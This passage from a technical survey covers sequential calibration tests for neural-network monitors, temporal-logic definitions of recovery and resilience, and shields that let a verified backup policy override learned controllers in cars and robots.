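The sample sizes above apply only if the engineer chooses $n$ in advance and checks once. A deployed network needs repeated checks, and a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), solve this with e-values, which have a simple reading as bets. Start with a capital of 1. Suppose the network's confidence in an obstacle is $p$, and the engineer suspects that the true probability is $q$. Multiply the capital by $q/p$ if there is an obstacle and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if there is none. If $p$ is right, the expected factor is

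$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p}=1$$

so nobody can expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 to 5%, however long the test runs and whenever the engineer looks. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, an obstacle multiplies the capital by 0.78 and an empty frame triples it. If obstacles really occur 70% of the time, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 20 frames.

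This test checks a stronger property than calibration on average, because $p$ has to be right given everything seen so far. A network that always outputs 0.6 may be calibrated over a year and still fail the test during a month when obstacles are common. I think this strictness is an advantage for a safety monitor. But the test would reject almost any network if applied to consecutive video frames, because an obstacle in one frame makes an obstacle in the next nearly certain. The bets should therefore be on separate encounters.

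In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied e-values to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One family of models was overconfident mainly in particular episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge in the euro area after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed such episodes, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in these tests.

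Year-ahead forecasts made every month overlap, so multiplying all the factors together is no longer valid. One remedy is to split the forecasts into twelve interleaved series, average the highest capital each has reached, and raise the rejection threshold at the 5% level from 20 to about 135.

Another monitor, PITMonitor, detects only changes in calibration. Farran (2026) proved in *When Your Model Stops Working* that its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. A network that has been overconfident by the same amount since launch counts as stable, so a team has to establish calibration at launch by other means. PITMonitor also compares each new case with a record of earlier ones. As cases from after a change join that record, the evidence of the change fades, so PITMonitor may never detect a change that it misses early.

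### Late, missing and unreliable labels

A sequential guarantee still holds when labels arrive late, provided the delay is independent of the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves such a result for a related monitor, which processes labels in order of arrival and fixes each bet before the next batch. The condition could easily fail for a car, because drivers complain about needless braking at once, while correct braking is labelled only at routine review. If the first three labels to arrive were all for empty frames at confidence 0.9, the capital in the example above would rise from 1 to 27, and a perfectly calibrated network would fail the test.

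Some outcomes are never observed. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Ulichney and Coston (2026) show in *Beyond the Training Distribution* how to estimate a model's average loss, such as its Brier score, in a new population when some outcomes are missing. Their method gives more weight to observed cases whose outcomes were unlikely to be observed. It requires four assumptions. Two can't be tested directly on the data: that the decision to lend depended only on recorded facts, and that the same facts imply the same risks in both populations. The other two are that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan and that the two populations overlap enough. If a bank refuses everyone without an income, it has no data on whether they would repay, and weighting can't replace that data.

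Unreliable labels are easier to handle if their error rates are known. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses these rates to correct the observed frequencies. Suppose an annotator reports an obstacle in 95% of the frames that have one and in 10% of those that don't, regardless of the network's confidence. If the annotator reports obstacles in 78% of the frames at a given confidence, the true frequency is $(0.78-0.10)/(0.95-0.10) = 0.8$.

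### When the inputs change

If only the mix of inputs changes, old labels remain useful. Gupta and colleagues weight each labelled case by how common its input is in the new setting relative to the old one. For the two cities described earlier, the clear silhouettes get weight $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and the dim smudges $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and the weighted frequency of obstacles is 0.78, the correct value. The error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. Here the ratio is 4, so the bound grows 16-fold, and restoring it would take 256 times the data. That is a worst-case figure, and the actual loss is probably far smaller.

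If the probability of an obstacle given the same image changes in the new city, unlabelled images from that city cannot reveal the change. Two cities could produce identical images but have obstacle rates of 0.25 and 0.75, so any output would be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, with the same minimum error of 0.25.

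They also measured what happens when language models that grade answers move from one task to another. A formal test for failed recalibration had a 13% chance of detecting a failure, even with 1,024 labels from each task. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a similar adjustment fitted on the old task. So temperature scaling was more useful in practice when a few new cases were labelled, even though no distribution-free guarantee is possible for it.

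### Coverage in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that is easy to confuse with calibration. It outputs a set of labels $C(x)$ such that

$$\Pr[\,y\in C(x)\,]\ge 1-\alpha$$

This requires only that the labelled cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*).

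For each labelled case, the method computes a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label, for example 1 minus the probability given to that label. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new frame contains every label that scores no higher. The score of the new frame's true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so the set contains that label at least 90% of the time.

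This needs no bins and works for any network, however miscalibrated, because the sets grow when the network's output is uninformative. If the probability of an obstacle is 50% given any frame, at least 80% of the sets must contain both labels. The 90% coverage is an average over all frames, so where only 5% of frames have an obstacle, always answering {clear} achieves 95% coverage and misses every obstacle. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines guarantees for each label separately and finds that they also require labels from the new setting if the data can change without restriction.

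Calibration ties each confidence level to the frequency of the predicted outcome. A controller needs that frequency to weigh the risk of a needless stop against the risk of a collision. If it receives only the set {obstacle, clear}, it cannot distinguish a frame with a 30% chance of an obstacle from one with a 90% chance.

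## What recoverability means

An engineer writing a recovery requirement for the braking car has to choose whether to specify that recovery is always possible, that it always happens, or that it happens within a deadline.

### Possible, certain and timely recovery

Consider a system with two states, normal and failed. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other state. Let φ be true in the normal state and false in the failed one.

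Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching-time logic, meaning its formulas describe the whole tree of a system's possible futures. Each operator combines a letter for paths with a letter for moments. **A** means "on every path" and **E** means "on some path", while **G** and **F** mean "at every moment" and "at some moment", as before.

| Claim | Formula | In the two-state system |
|---|---|---|
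| Recovery is always possible | **AG EF** φ | True, because the failed state has an exit |
| Recovery always happens | **AG AF** φ | False, because the system can stay in the failed state forever |
| Recovery happens within 5 steps | **AG AF**$^{\le 5}$ φ | False, for the same reason |

Recovery within a deadline implies that recovery always happens, which in turn implies that it is always possible.

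Linear-time logics, including signal temporal logic, don't have the path quantifiers **A** and **E**. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016) gives the usual rule that a linear-time formula holds of a system when every path from every initial state satisfies it. "Recovery always happens" can then be written simply as **GF** φ.

No linear-time formula can express "recovery is always possible", written **AG EF** φ in CTL. Deleting the step from the failed state back to the normal one makes **AG EF** φ false, but any linear-time formula that held before still holds, because every remaining path was already a path of the original system. Conversely, according to *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026), CTL cannot express the linear-time formula **FG** φ, which means that from some moment on φ holds forever.

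The same argument shows that possible recovery is not a trace property, because removing traces from a system can make recovery impossible but never breaks a trace property. A test run also can't show that recovery was impossible, since a car that stays stuck for an hour may have had a way out at every moment.

**E** also does not specify who chooses the path. If the model includes other drivers, the car may be able to get back only if one of them gives way. An extension of CTL to several players can express the stronger requirement that the controller can bring the car back whatever the other drivers do.

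### Self-stabilisation

The oldest of the main definitions comes from distributed computing. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) considered processes that must coordinate without a central controller. Some states of the whole system are "legitimate", and the system is self-stabilising if, from any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves.

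*Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (Rickmann, 2015) sets out the two parts of the modern definition, convergence and closure. Convergence means that every execution reaches a legitimate state, whatever state it starts in. Closure means that the system then stays in legitimate states unless a new fault occurs. The usual way to prove convergence is to find a quantity that decreases with every step until the system reaches a legitimate state, much like a Lyapunov function for a control loop.

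Because the definition covers every starting state, it covers every fault that corrupts the system's memory and then stops. In *Self-Stabilizing Automatic Repeat Request Algorithms*, Dolev, Hanemann and colleagues (2020) point out that network protocols often number their messages with a 64-bit counter, assuming it will never run out, but a single fault can set the counter to its maximum. Their protocol uses labels of a fixed size and recovers from any initial contents of the sender, receiver and network. Since the network has no fixed speed, they measure recovery time as the length of the longest chain of messages in which each depends on the one before, and prove that it is at most 8.

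Weak stabilisation requires only that some execution from each state reaches a legitimate one. It uses **EF** where self-stabilisation uses **AF**, and it is easier to prove. For an algorithm that arranges a network's nodes in a chain, Rickmann's thesis proves closure and weak convergence from every starting state, but full convergence only in two special cases.

*Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) proves that weakly stabilising protocols can solve strictly more problems than self-stabilising ones. It also shows that, under practical assumptions about the order in which processes act, a deterministic weakly stabilising protocol can be converted into one that recovers with probability 1. For example, if the two-state system leaves the failed state with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance that it is still there after 50 steps is about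 0.5%. **AG AF** φ is still false because there is a path that never leaves the failed state, but that path has probability zero. This argument fails if an adversary, rather than chance, chooses the steps.

Dolev and colleagues assume that faults leave the program code intact. For a neural network, it is not obvious what counts as code. The weights determine the behaviour, as a program does, but they usually sit in ordinary memory along with the data. If faults can change the weights, they can turn the network into any other network of the same shape, and the system can recover only by reloading the weights from a protected copy.

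### Signal temporal logic

Self-stabilisation sets no deadline, and a car needs one. Signal temporal logic (STL) starts from comparisons such as "the distance is at least 5 metres" and adds time limits. Evaluated at time $t$, its operators have these meanings:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | φ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | φ holds at every moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
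| $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment from $t$ until then |

A round bracket leaves out the endpoint, so $[0,3)$ covers steps 0, 1 and 2.

STL also has a standard score, called robustness, for how well a trace satisfies a formula. For "the distance is at least 5 metres", a distance of 7 metres scores 2 and a distance of 4 metres scores −1. **G** takes the lowest score in its window and **F** takes the highest. Robustness measures how large a violation is but not how long it lasts. A car that drops to 4 metres for one step scores −1 on the requirement to always stay at least 5 metres away, and so does a car that stays at 4 metres for a minute.

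Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore defined resilience in terms of time:

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \;=\; \neg\varphi\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi$$

The system may violate φ for at most α steps (recoverability), and once φ returns it must hold for at least β steps (durability).

Take α = 5, β = 3 and this trace:

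| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | false | false | true | false | false | true | true | true |

This trace satisfies the ordinary stabilisation formula, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,3)}\,\varphi$, because φ holds for three steps from step 5. It doesn't satisfy the resilience formula, because the part before **U** requires φ to be false until the recovery that counts. Only the recovery at step 2 can count, and it lasts only one step.

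The score is a pair. If φ first becomes true after $t_{rec}$ steps and then holds for $t_{dur}$ steps, the score is

$$(\alpha - t_{rec},\; t_{dur} - \beta)$$

The pair here is (5 − 2, 1 − 3) = (3, −2), so the car recovered three steps early, but the recovery ended two steps too soon. A trace satisfies the formula when neither number is negative.

Counting only the first recovery makes the score unambiguous, but it also means that making the car's behaviour worse at one step can turn a failure into a pass. If φ had also been false at step 2, the trace would have five bad steps followed by three good ones, its score would be (0, 0), and it would satisfy the formula. The stabilisation formula doesn't have this problem, because an extra good step can never make it false. An engineer whose sensors flicker may therefore want to smooth φ before applying the resilience formula.

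The formula also covers only one failure, so a requirement for the whole journey needs another operator. Chen and colleagues suggest $\mathbf{G}_I\,R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ for every recovery in an interval $I$. Taken literally, this is much stricter. It applies $R$ at every moment, including the last good step before a new failure, where φ has only one step left to run. If β is at least 2, the formula therefore forbids any new failure in $I$ after the first recovery. To allow several failures, the engineer can apply $R$ only while φ is false:

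$$\mathbf{G}_I\,\big(\neg\varphi \Rightarrow R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)\big)$$

### Comparing pairs

Fast recovery and lasting recovery often conflict. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has drifted out of its lane. Steering back hard returns it quickly but may carry it out the other side, while steering gently takes longer but keeps it in the lane afterwards. There is no general rule for how much speed is worth how much durability, so the paper's score includes a separate number for each.

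Pairs are compared first by adding the signs of their two numbers (1, 0 or −1), and the pair with the higher total ranks higher. The pair (1, 1) therefore ranks above (−2, 3), which misses the recovery deadline. If the totals are equal, one pair ranks higher only if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one. Neither (2, 5) nor (3, 3) ranks above the other, so a formula that joins two resilience requirements with "or" can have both pairs as its score. A flaw in the rule is that it ranks (0, 0) and (3, −2) as equally good, although only the trace with (0, 0) satisfies the formula.

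The first case study is a simulated drone that delivers packages to two roofs. The flight lasts 130 seconds, and α and β are both 4 seconds. The load makes the drone spiral on its way up, so it repeatedly comes too close to a building.

| Requirement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 120 m | (4, 126) | The drone never broke the limit |
| Begin a three-second hover at the second roof by 65 s | (−0.2, 65.05) | It was 4.2 s late |
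| Stay at least 1.5 m from buildings for the rest of the flight | (−73.3, 48.7) | Its last violation ended after 77.3 s |

Under the third score, the whole spiral counts as one long failure. When Chen and colleagues instead applied $R$ to the distance at each moment, they got two worst pairs. The first, (−0.25, 5.8), means that a violation lasted 4.25 seconds and was followed by 9.8 seconds at a safe distance. The second, (4, −4), arises only because the recording ends, which leaves no time for durability.

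The second study simulates a flock of 30 birds for 500 seconds, with α and β both set to 30 seconds. During three periods, 20 of the birds are randomly displaced by up to 20 metres. The flock was still split at 130.2 seconds, came back together at 202.9 and split again at 250.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the flocking model is resilient, but this recovery came 42.7 seconds after their own limit. The durability figure of 47.2 seconds is also hard to interpret, because it depended largely on when the experimenters chose to start the next round of displacements, at 250 seconds.

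Both studies score single simulated runs of hand-written controllers. They show that the scores can be computed and interpreted but prove nothing about other runs.

### Resilience as the largest tolerable disturbance

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, use "resilience" for a different quantity. They fix a temporal requirement ψ and a starting state $x$, then ask how large a disturbance the system can withstand:

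$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every trajectory from } x \text{ with disturbances up to } \varepsilon \text{ satisfies } \psi\}$$

If the undisturbed trajectory already violates ψ, the resilience is zero.

In the loop from the section on control, a small deviation halves at every step. If the deviation starts at 0.4 and there are no disturbances, it falls to 0.05 by step 3. If ψ requires a deviation of at most 0.1 at that step, the margin is 0.05. A disturbance of up to ε per step can add ε + 0.5ε + 0.25ε = 1.75ε, so the resilience is 0.05/1.75, or about 0.029. The ordinary robustness score is 0.05 because it measures how far the finished trajectory could shift before violating ψ, ignoring how the system carries earlier disturbances forward.

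In one example, nine rooms have to cool from 24–25 °C to 21–22 °C in exactly three steps, and the outside temperature may differ from its assumed value by up to 2.23 °C. For more complicated systems, the computed resilience depends partly on the method. Two methods gave lower bounds of 0.0042 and 0.0121 on the resilience of a cruise controller. For an electric motor, a sampling method gave 0.0485 with 99% confidence, but some of 1,000 random trajectories with disturbances within that limit still violated the requirement.

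*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to continuous time and STL. It distinguishes the defined property from fault tolerance, which concerns detecting specific failures and recovering from them. If ψ requires the car to always keep its distance, $g_\psi$ measures how well the car resists disturbances but does not measure what happens after a violation. The definition measures recovery only if ψ itself describes recovery, as $R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ does.

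### Frequent short failures

With α = 5 and β = 3, a car can violate φ for five of every eight steps, forever, and still satisfy $\mathbf{G}(\neg\varphi \Rightarrow R_{5,3}(\varphi))$. In general, the formula allows φ to fail up to α/(α+β) of the time. Raising β to 595 lowers this limit to under 1%, but also forbids two one-step failures ten steps apart, which may be harmless.

A limit on total time is more direct. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an artificial pancreas, whose user may have episodes of low blood sugar that are each short but too frequent. The paper adds an operator $\mathbf{C}_I^{\tau}\varphi$, which means that φ holds for at least τ steps in total during $I$. For a car modelled at ten steps a second, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{C}_{[0,600)}^{594}\,\varphi$ allows φ to fail for at most six steps in any minute.

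Over a fixed number of steps, STL can express a limit on bad steps by listing every permitted combination of good and bad steps, although the paper states that it cannot. Such a list is impractical because there are about 63 trillion combinations for exactly six bad steps in 600. The new operator is therefore needed for practical rather than theoretical reasons.

It can also matter whether one recovery settles several failures. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six versions of "every request gets a response". The standard formula, $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{req} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{resp})$, lets one later response settle two requests. That suits a car, which needs to open the gap only once however many frames its detector missed, but not a machine that has spoiled three parts and has to replace each of them. If the number of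 outstanding repairs is unlimited, ordinary linear-time logic can't express the requirement that each failure gets its own repair.

The formulas for recovery time also don't measure how severe a failure is. A car that comes within 4.9 metres of an obstacle for a second can get the same score as one that hits it. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) instead describes a disruption by its peak, how fast it dies down and its cumulative impact. Within STL, the engineer can add a minimum distance, such as one metre, that the car must keep even while it is recovering.

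### Degraded modes and stopping

Suppose low sun blinds the camera and the car continues at 30 km/h on radar alone. Whether it has recovered depends on φ. If φ concerns only distance, it has. If φ includes normal speed, it hasn't. An engineer can specify both levels, with $\varphi_{low}$ for the reduced service and $\varphi_{full}$ for the normal one:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{fault} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(\varphi_{low}\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,600]}\;\varphi_{full})\big)$$

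With time in seconds, the car must reach the reduced level within 2 seconds and keep to it until full service returns, at most 10 minutes later. (If full service returns within those 2 seconds, it can skip the reduced level.)

Unless its specification defines a degraded mode, a controller may do anything after a fault. Many methods generate controllers from requirements of the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) points out that the guarantees lapse as soon as an assumption fails. Its example is a device that grants two others access to a shared data channel and must grant nothing while someone has locked the channel. The original specification assumes that nobody ever locks it. An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and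 the rule against granting access during a lock. The paper instead weakens the assumption to say that every lock eventually ends. The device can then wait for the lock to end, and all the original guarantees survive.

Under the original braking requirement, a car that stops for good also counts as recovered. Rickmann describes a classification of fault tolerance that includes this case. A fail-safe system stays safe after a fault but may stop making progress, like traffic lights that all turn red. A nonmasking system, such as a self-stabilising one, may be unsafe for a while but eventually resumes its service. A masking system stays safe and continues its service, so its users never notice the fault.

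Stopping may be the right response for a car in a quiet street, but it is a poor one on a motorway and not an option for a drone in flight. An engineer who wants the system to resume service has to include progress in φ, for example by requiring the car to move again within a minute once the road is clear. Dolev and colleagues do this by defining acceptable behaviour over whole executions instead of single states. Their protocol has to deliver infinitely many messages, so staying silent does not count as recovery.

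### Recovery from what, and to what

All of these definitions depend on what the engineer accepts as φ. If every state is legitimate, every system is self-stabilising. They depend equally on a fault model, the list of failures or disturbances from which the system has to recover. Rickmann lists several standard kinds, which look like this for the braking camera:

| Fault | What happens | Braking camera |
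|---|---|---|
| Crash | The component stops for good | The camera goes dark |
| Omission | It skips some actions | It drops frames |
| Crash and recovery | It restarts, often without its stored information | It reboots and loses its earlier frames |
| Byzantine | It does anything at all, including harm | An attacker supplies false images |
| Transient | Something corrupts its state but not its program | A memory error changes a stored distance |

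No single recovery requirement suits every failure in the table. A camera that reboots can resume work in a few seconds. If the camera crashes and does not restart, the car needs another sensor, and if it sends false images, the car needs some way to detect them.

Learned components add a failure that fits none of these rows well. A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun may still be executing its program correctly with the weights it was given. The engineer has to list such misses explicitly, perhaps as "the detector misses an obstacle in at most 15 consecutive frames". The recovery proof can then use that limit, but the limit usually has to come from data, which raises the same difficulties as calibration claims.

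Each definition handles the fault model differently. In CTL, the fault model consists of the steps into failed states, and if the system model omits them, **AG EF** φ can be true just because nothing ever goes wrong. Self-stabilisation allows any corruption of the state but assumes that faults then stop for long enough for the system to recover. The disturbance-based definition allows any disturbance up to ε, which suits disturbances like wind better than faults like a dead camera. The STL resilience formula has no fault model and scores whatever happened in a trace, so a car tested only on clear days can get an excellent score.

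The fault model also has to limit how often faults occur. If the car needs 5 seconds to recover and a new fault arrives every 3 seconds, no requirement for lasting recovery can hold. A complete requirement could therefore be that, if only listed faults occur and they are at least 60 seconds apart, then

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\neg\varphi \Rightarrow R_{5,50}(\varphi)\big)$$

again with time in seconds. If a second fault arrives after 20 seconds, the car satisfies this requirement whatever it does, so the engineer needs a weaker one for that case, such as coming to a controlled stop.

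## Proving that a learned controller recovers

Suppose a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) decides how hard the car accelerates or brakes. Proofs about such a network take a lot of work and have to be redone whenever it is retrained. A common alternative is to leave the network unverified and rely on a monitor and a simpler verified controller, as described in the first section. In a shield, or safety filter, the simpler controller is a backup policy, such as full braking, with a proved safe region. The monitor is a switch that lets the network act only while the backup policy could still bring the car to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed a version that makes no assumptions about the learned policy.

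### Invariant and recoverable sets

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give definitions that fit several such designs. A set of states is invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. Let $C$ be the set of permitted states, and let $S_0$ be a set inside $C$ that is invariant under the backup policy. If $x_b(t)$ is the state that the backup policy reaches from $x$ after time $t$, the recoverable set for the horizon $T$ is

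$$R = \{x \in C :\; x_b(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \in [0,T],\; x_b(T) \in S_0\}$$

A region of attraction has no deadline, whereas here the system must reach $S_0$ by time $T$ without leaving $C$ on the way.

For the braking car, the state is its distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle and its speed $v$. $C$ requires a distance of at least 5 metres, and $S_0$ contains the states in which the car stands still at a permitted distance with its brakes on. If full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², it stops after $v^2/16$ metres. With a horizon of 3 seconds, a state is recoverable if

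$$d - v^2/16 \ge 5 \;\wedge\; v \le 24$$

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses the same idea for a robot, whose state is recoverable if the robot can safely brake to a stop.

### Three decisions on the way to an obstacle

For example, the switch could decide every half second whether to let the network act. It would simulate the network's command for half a second, followed by full braking, and allow the command only if the whole simulated path stayed at a permitted distance.

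| Distance and speed now | Network's command | Half a second later | Where full braking would then stop the car | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 m, 20 m/s | Hold speed | 32 m, 20 m/s | 7 m before the obstacle | Network |
| 32 m, 20 m/s | Hold speed | 22 m, 20 m/s | 3 m past the obstacle's position | Backup |
| 23 m, 16 m/s | Brake at 6 m/s² | 15.75 m, 13 m/s | 5.2 m before the obstacle | Network |

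At the second decision the backup policy brakes fully, which takes the car to 23 m and 16 m/s. The network then proposes a command that passes, so it gets control back.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani et al., 2024) outlines the proof, which is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the network acts, the switch has already checked that the next state is recoverable. If the backup policy acts, the next state lies on a path that leads to $S_0$, so it is recoverable too. Therefore, however the network chooses its commands, a car that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, all of which are permitted.

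The shield prevents violations by keeping recovery possible at every moment, by a known policy and within a known time. The resilience formulas instead describe what happens after a violation. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car is then outside the recoverable set. The switch would still select full braking, but the proof no longer applies.

The switch can also reject a safe plan, because it accepts a command only if the backup policy could still keep the car safe afterwards. Suppose that at 32 metres the network starts a lane change that takes one second. Half a second later, full braking could no longer stop the car in time, so the switch rejects the plan even though the completed lane change would avoid the obstacle. A variant called gatekeeper tries many switching times and would find that following the network's plan for one second, then braking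 in the empty lane, is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the network in control wherever the simpler switch does. With gatekeeper, however, the car spends part of the lane change in states where braking alone could not prevent a collision.

### A learned model of the dynamics

These simulations assume that the engineer knows how the car moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns the dynamics from data. Its statistical model, a Gaussian process, predicts the next state and an uncertainty that is larger where data are scarce. The shield uses this model to predict what happens if the network acts once and the backup policy acts for the remaining steps. For each step, it computes an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with high probability. The network may act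 only if every ellipsoid lies in the permitted region and the last one also lies in the invariant set.

Each decision now carries a small risk $\epsilon_t$ that the recovery would fail. The risk for a whole run is at most the sum:

$$\Pr[\text{violation during the run}] \le \sum_t \epsilon_t$$

If Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has a risk of $10^{-4}$ per step, a 1,000-step run is safe with probability at least 0.90. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so keeping the hourly risk below 1% allows a risk of about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per decision.

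If a run has no fixed end, the per-step risk limits must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as with $\epsilon_t = 6\epsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$. With a total risk of 0.1, the limit falls from about 0.06 at the first step to $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at the thousandth. The shield therefore becomes stricter the longer the robot runs, even if the danger stays the same. At such low risks, calculating the ellipsoids takes much less computation than sampling. Showing by simulation, with 99% confidence, that a risk is below $10^{-4}$ takes about 46,000 runs without a failure, and the shield would need that many for every decision.

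The guarantee is probabilistic and requires the true next state to lie within a stated multiple of the learned model's predicted uncertainty, and the spread of possible states to be close to a bell curve. Goodall and Belardinelli call a model that meets the first condition "well calibrated", but the condition limits the size of errors and does not compare confidence with frequency. They also assume that the backup policy and its invariant set are available in advance, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics. For Hopper, they derived the backup policy from the simulator.

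By the end of training, the shield prevented every violation in all ten test tasks. Some violations occurred early on, while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated. The learned policies remained unsafe without the shield. Shielding could also reduce reward. In a task that rewards a cart for moving at a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded policy earned 30.7 on average, while a method that limits violations only on average earned 152 and was safe in 98% of cases. On Hopper, the shield overrode the network at every step, so the perfect safety record there was due to the backup policy alone. The robot earned 1,000, exactly the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

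### A learned backup policy

A larger recoverable set gives the network more freedom. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) enlarges it by training the backup policy as well. A second neural network steers the system toward an equilibrium, and once the system is close, a linear controller with a proved invariant set takes over. The second network needs no proof of its own, because the shield simulates the backup policy from the current state, and if the simulation safely reaches the proved set, that state is recoverable. If the second network is poorly trained, the recoverable set is smaller, but the guarantee still holds inside it.

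Their shield adjusts the task network's command as little as possible, where the earlier switch would replace it. Let $m$ be the smallest safety margin along the simulated recovery. The shield limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \ge -\alpha m$$

For the braking car, $m = d - v^2/16 - 5$, and with acceleration $a$ it changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/8)$. Take $\alpha = 2$ per second. At 42 m and 20 m/s, the margin is 12 m and the network may even accelerate by up to 1.6 m/s². At 32 m and the same speed, the margin is 2 m and the car must brake at 6.4 m/s² or more. (The implemented rule applies a similar limit at every point of the simulated recovery, and would require about 7.0.)

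Within a known, deterministic model of the dynamics, a system that starts in the recoverable set is guaranteed to stay in the permitted region, whatever the task network proposes. Yun and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately leave that region. In one, a vehicle had to weave 2.5 metres to either side of a lane with a limit of 1.8 metres. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop 3.5 metres high under a 3-metre ceiling. Neither left the permitted region in 10,000 episodes.

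For the quadrotor, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. The typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield after training, no episode was safe. When they added it only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse.

In the same tests, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of its episodes under model predictive shielding, by up to 0.67 metres. That method also has a proof, but the implementation tested acted only at discrete moments and did not fully meet the proof's assumptions.

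### Recovery deadlines

The shields described so far keep the system out of forbidden states, but a recovery deadline also depends on how long ago the violation began. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends shielding to regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can recognise. In one example, from the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and a 31-state automaton tracks the deadline. When each game state is paired with an automaton state, meeting the deadline means avoiding the pairs in which time has run out.

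A timed recovery requirement such as "Whenever the car comes too close, it restores the distance within 30 steps" needs the same kind of automaton, so a shield could enforce recovery after a violation as well as prevent violations. The resilience formula, with its separate limits for recovery and durability, also needs only finite memory when time moves in steps. Goodall and Belardinelli do not test either requirement on a car.

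RECREG trains its backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. It blocks an action if following the backup policy afterwards would leave too high a risk of violation, and these risk limits again add up over the run. The guarantee is probabilistic, and its strength depends on the source of the shield's probabilities.

| Version | Source of the probabilities | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
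| Exact | Known in advance | Holds from the first step of training |
| Model-based | Counts of observed transitions | Holds with high probability after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | A learned estimate of the risk | Holds once the estimate has converged |
| Deep learning | A neural network that predicts the environment | Holds only if the network is accurate enough |

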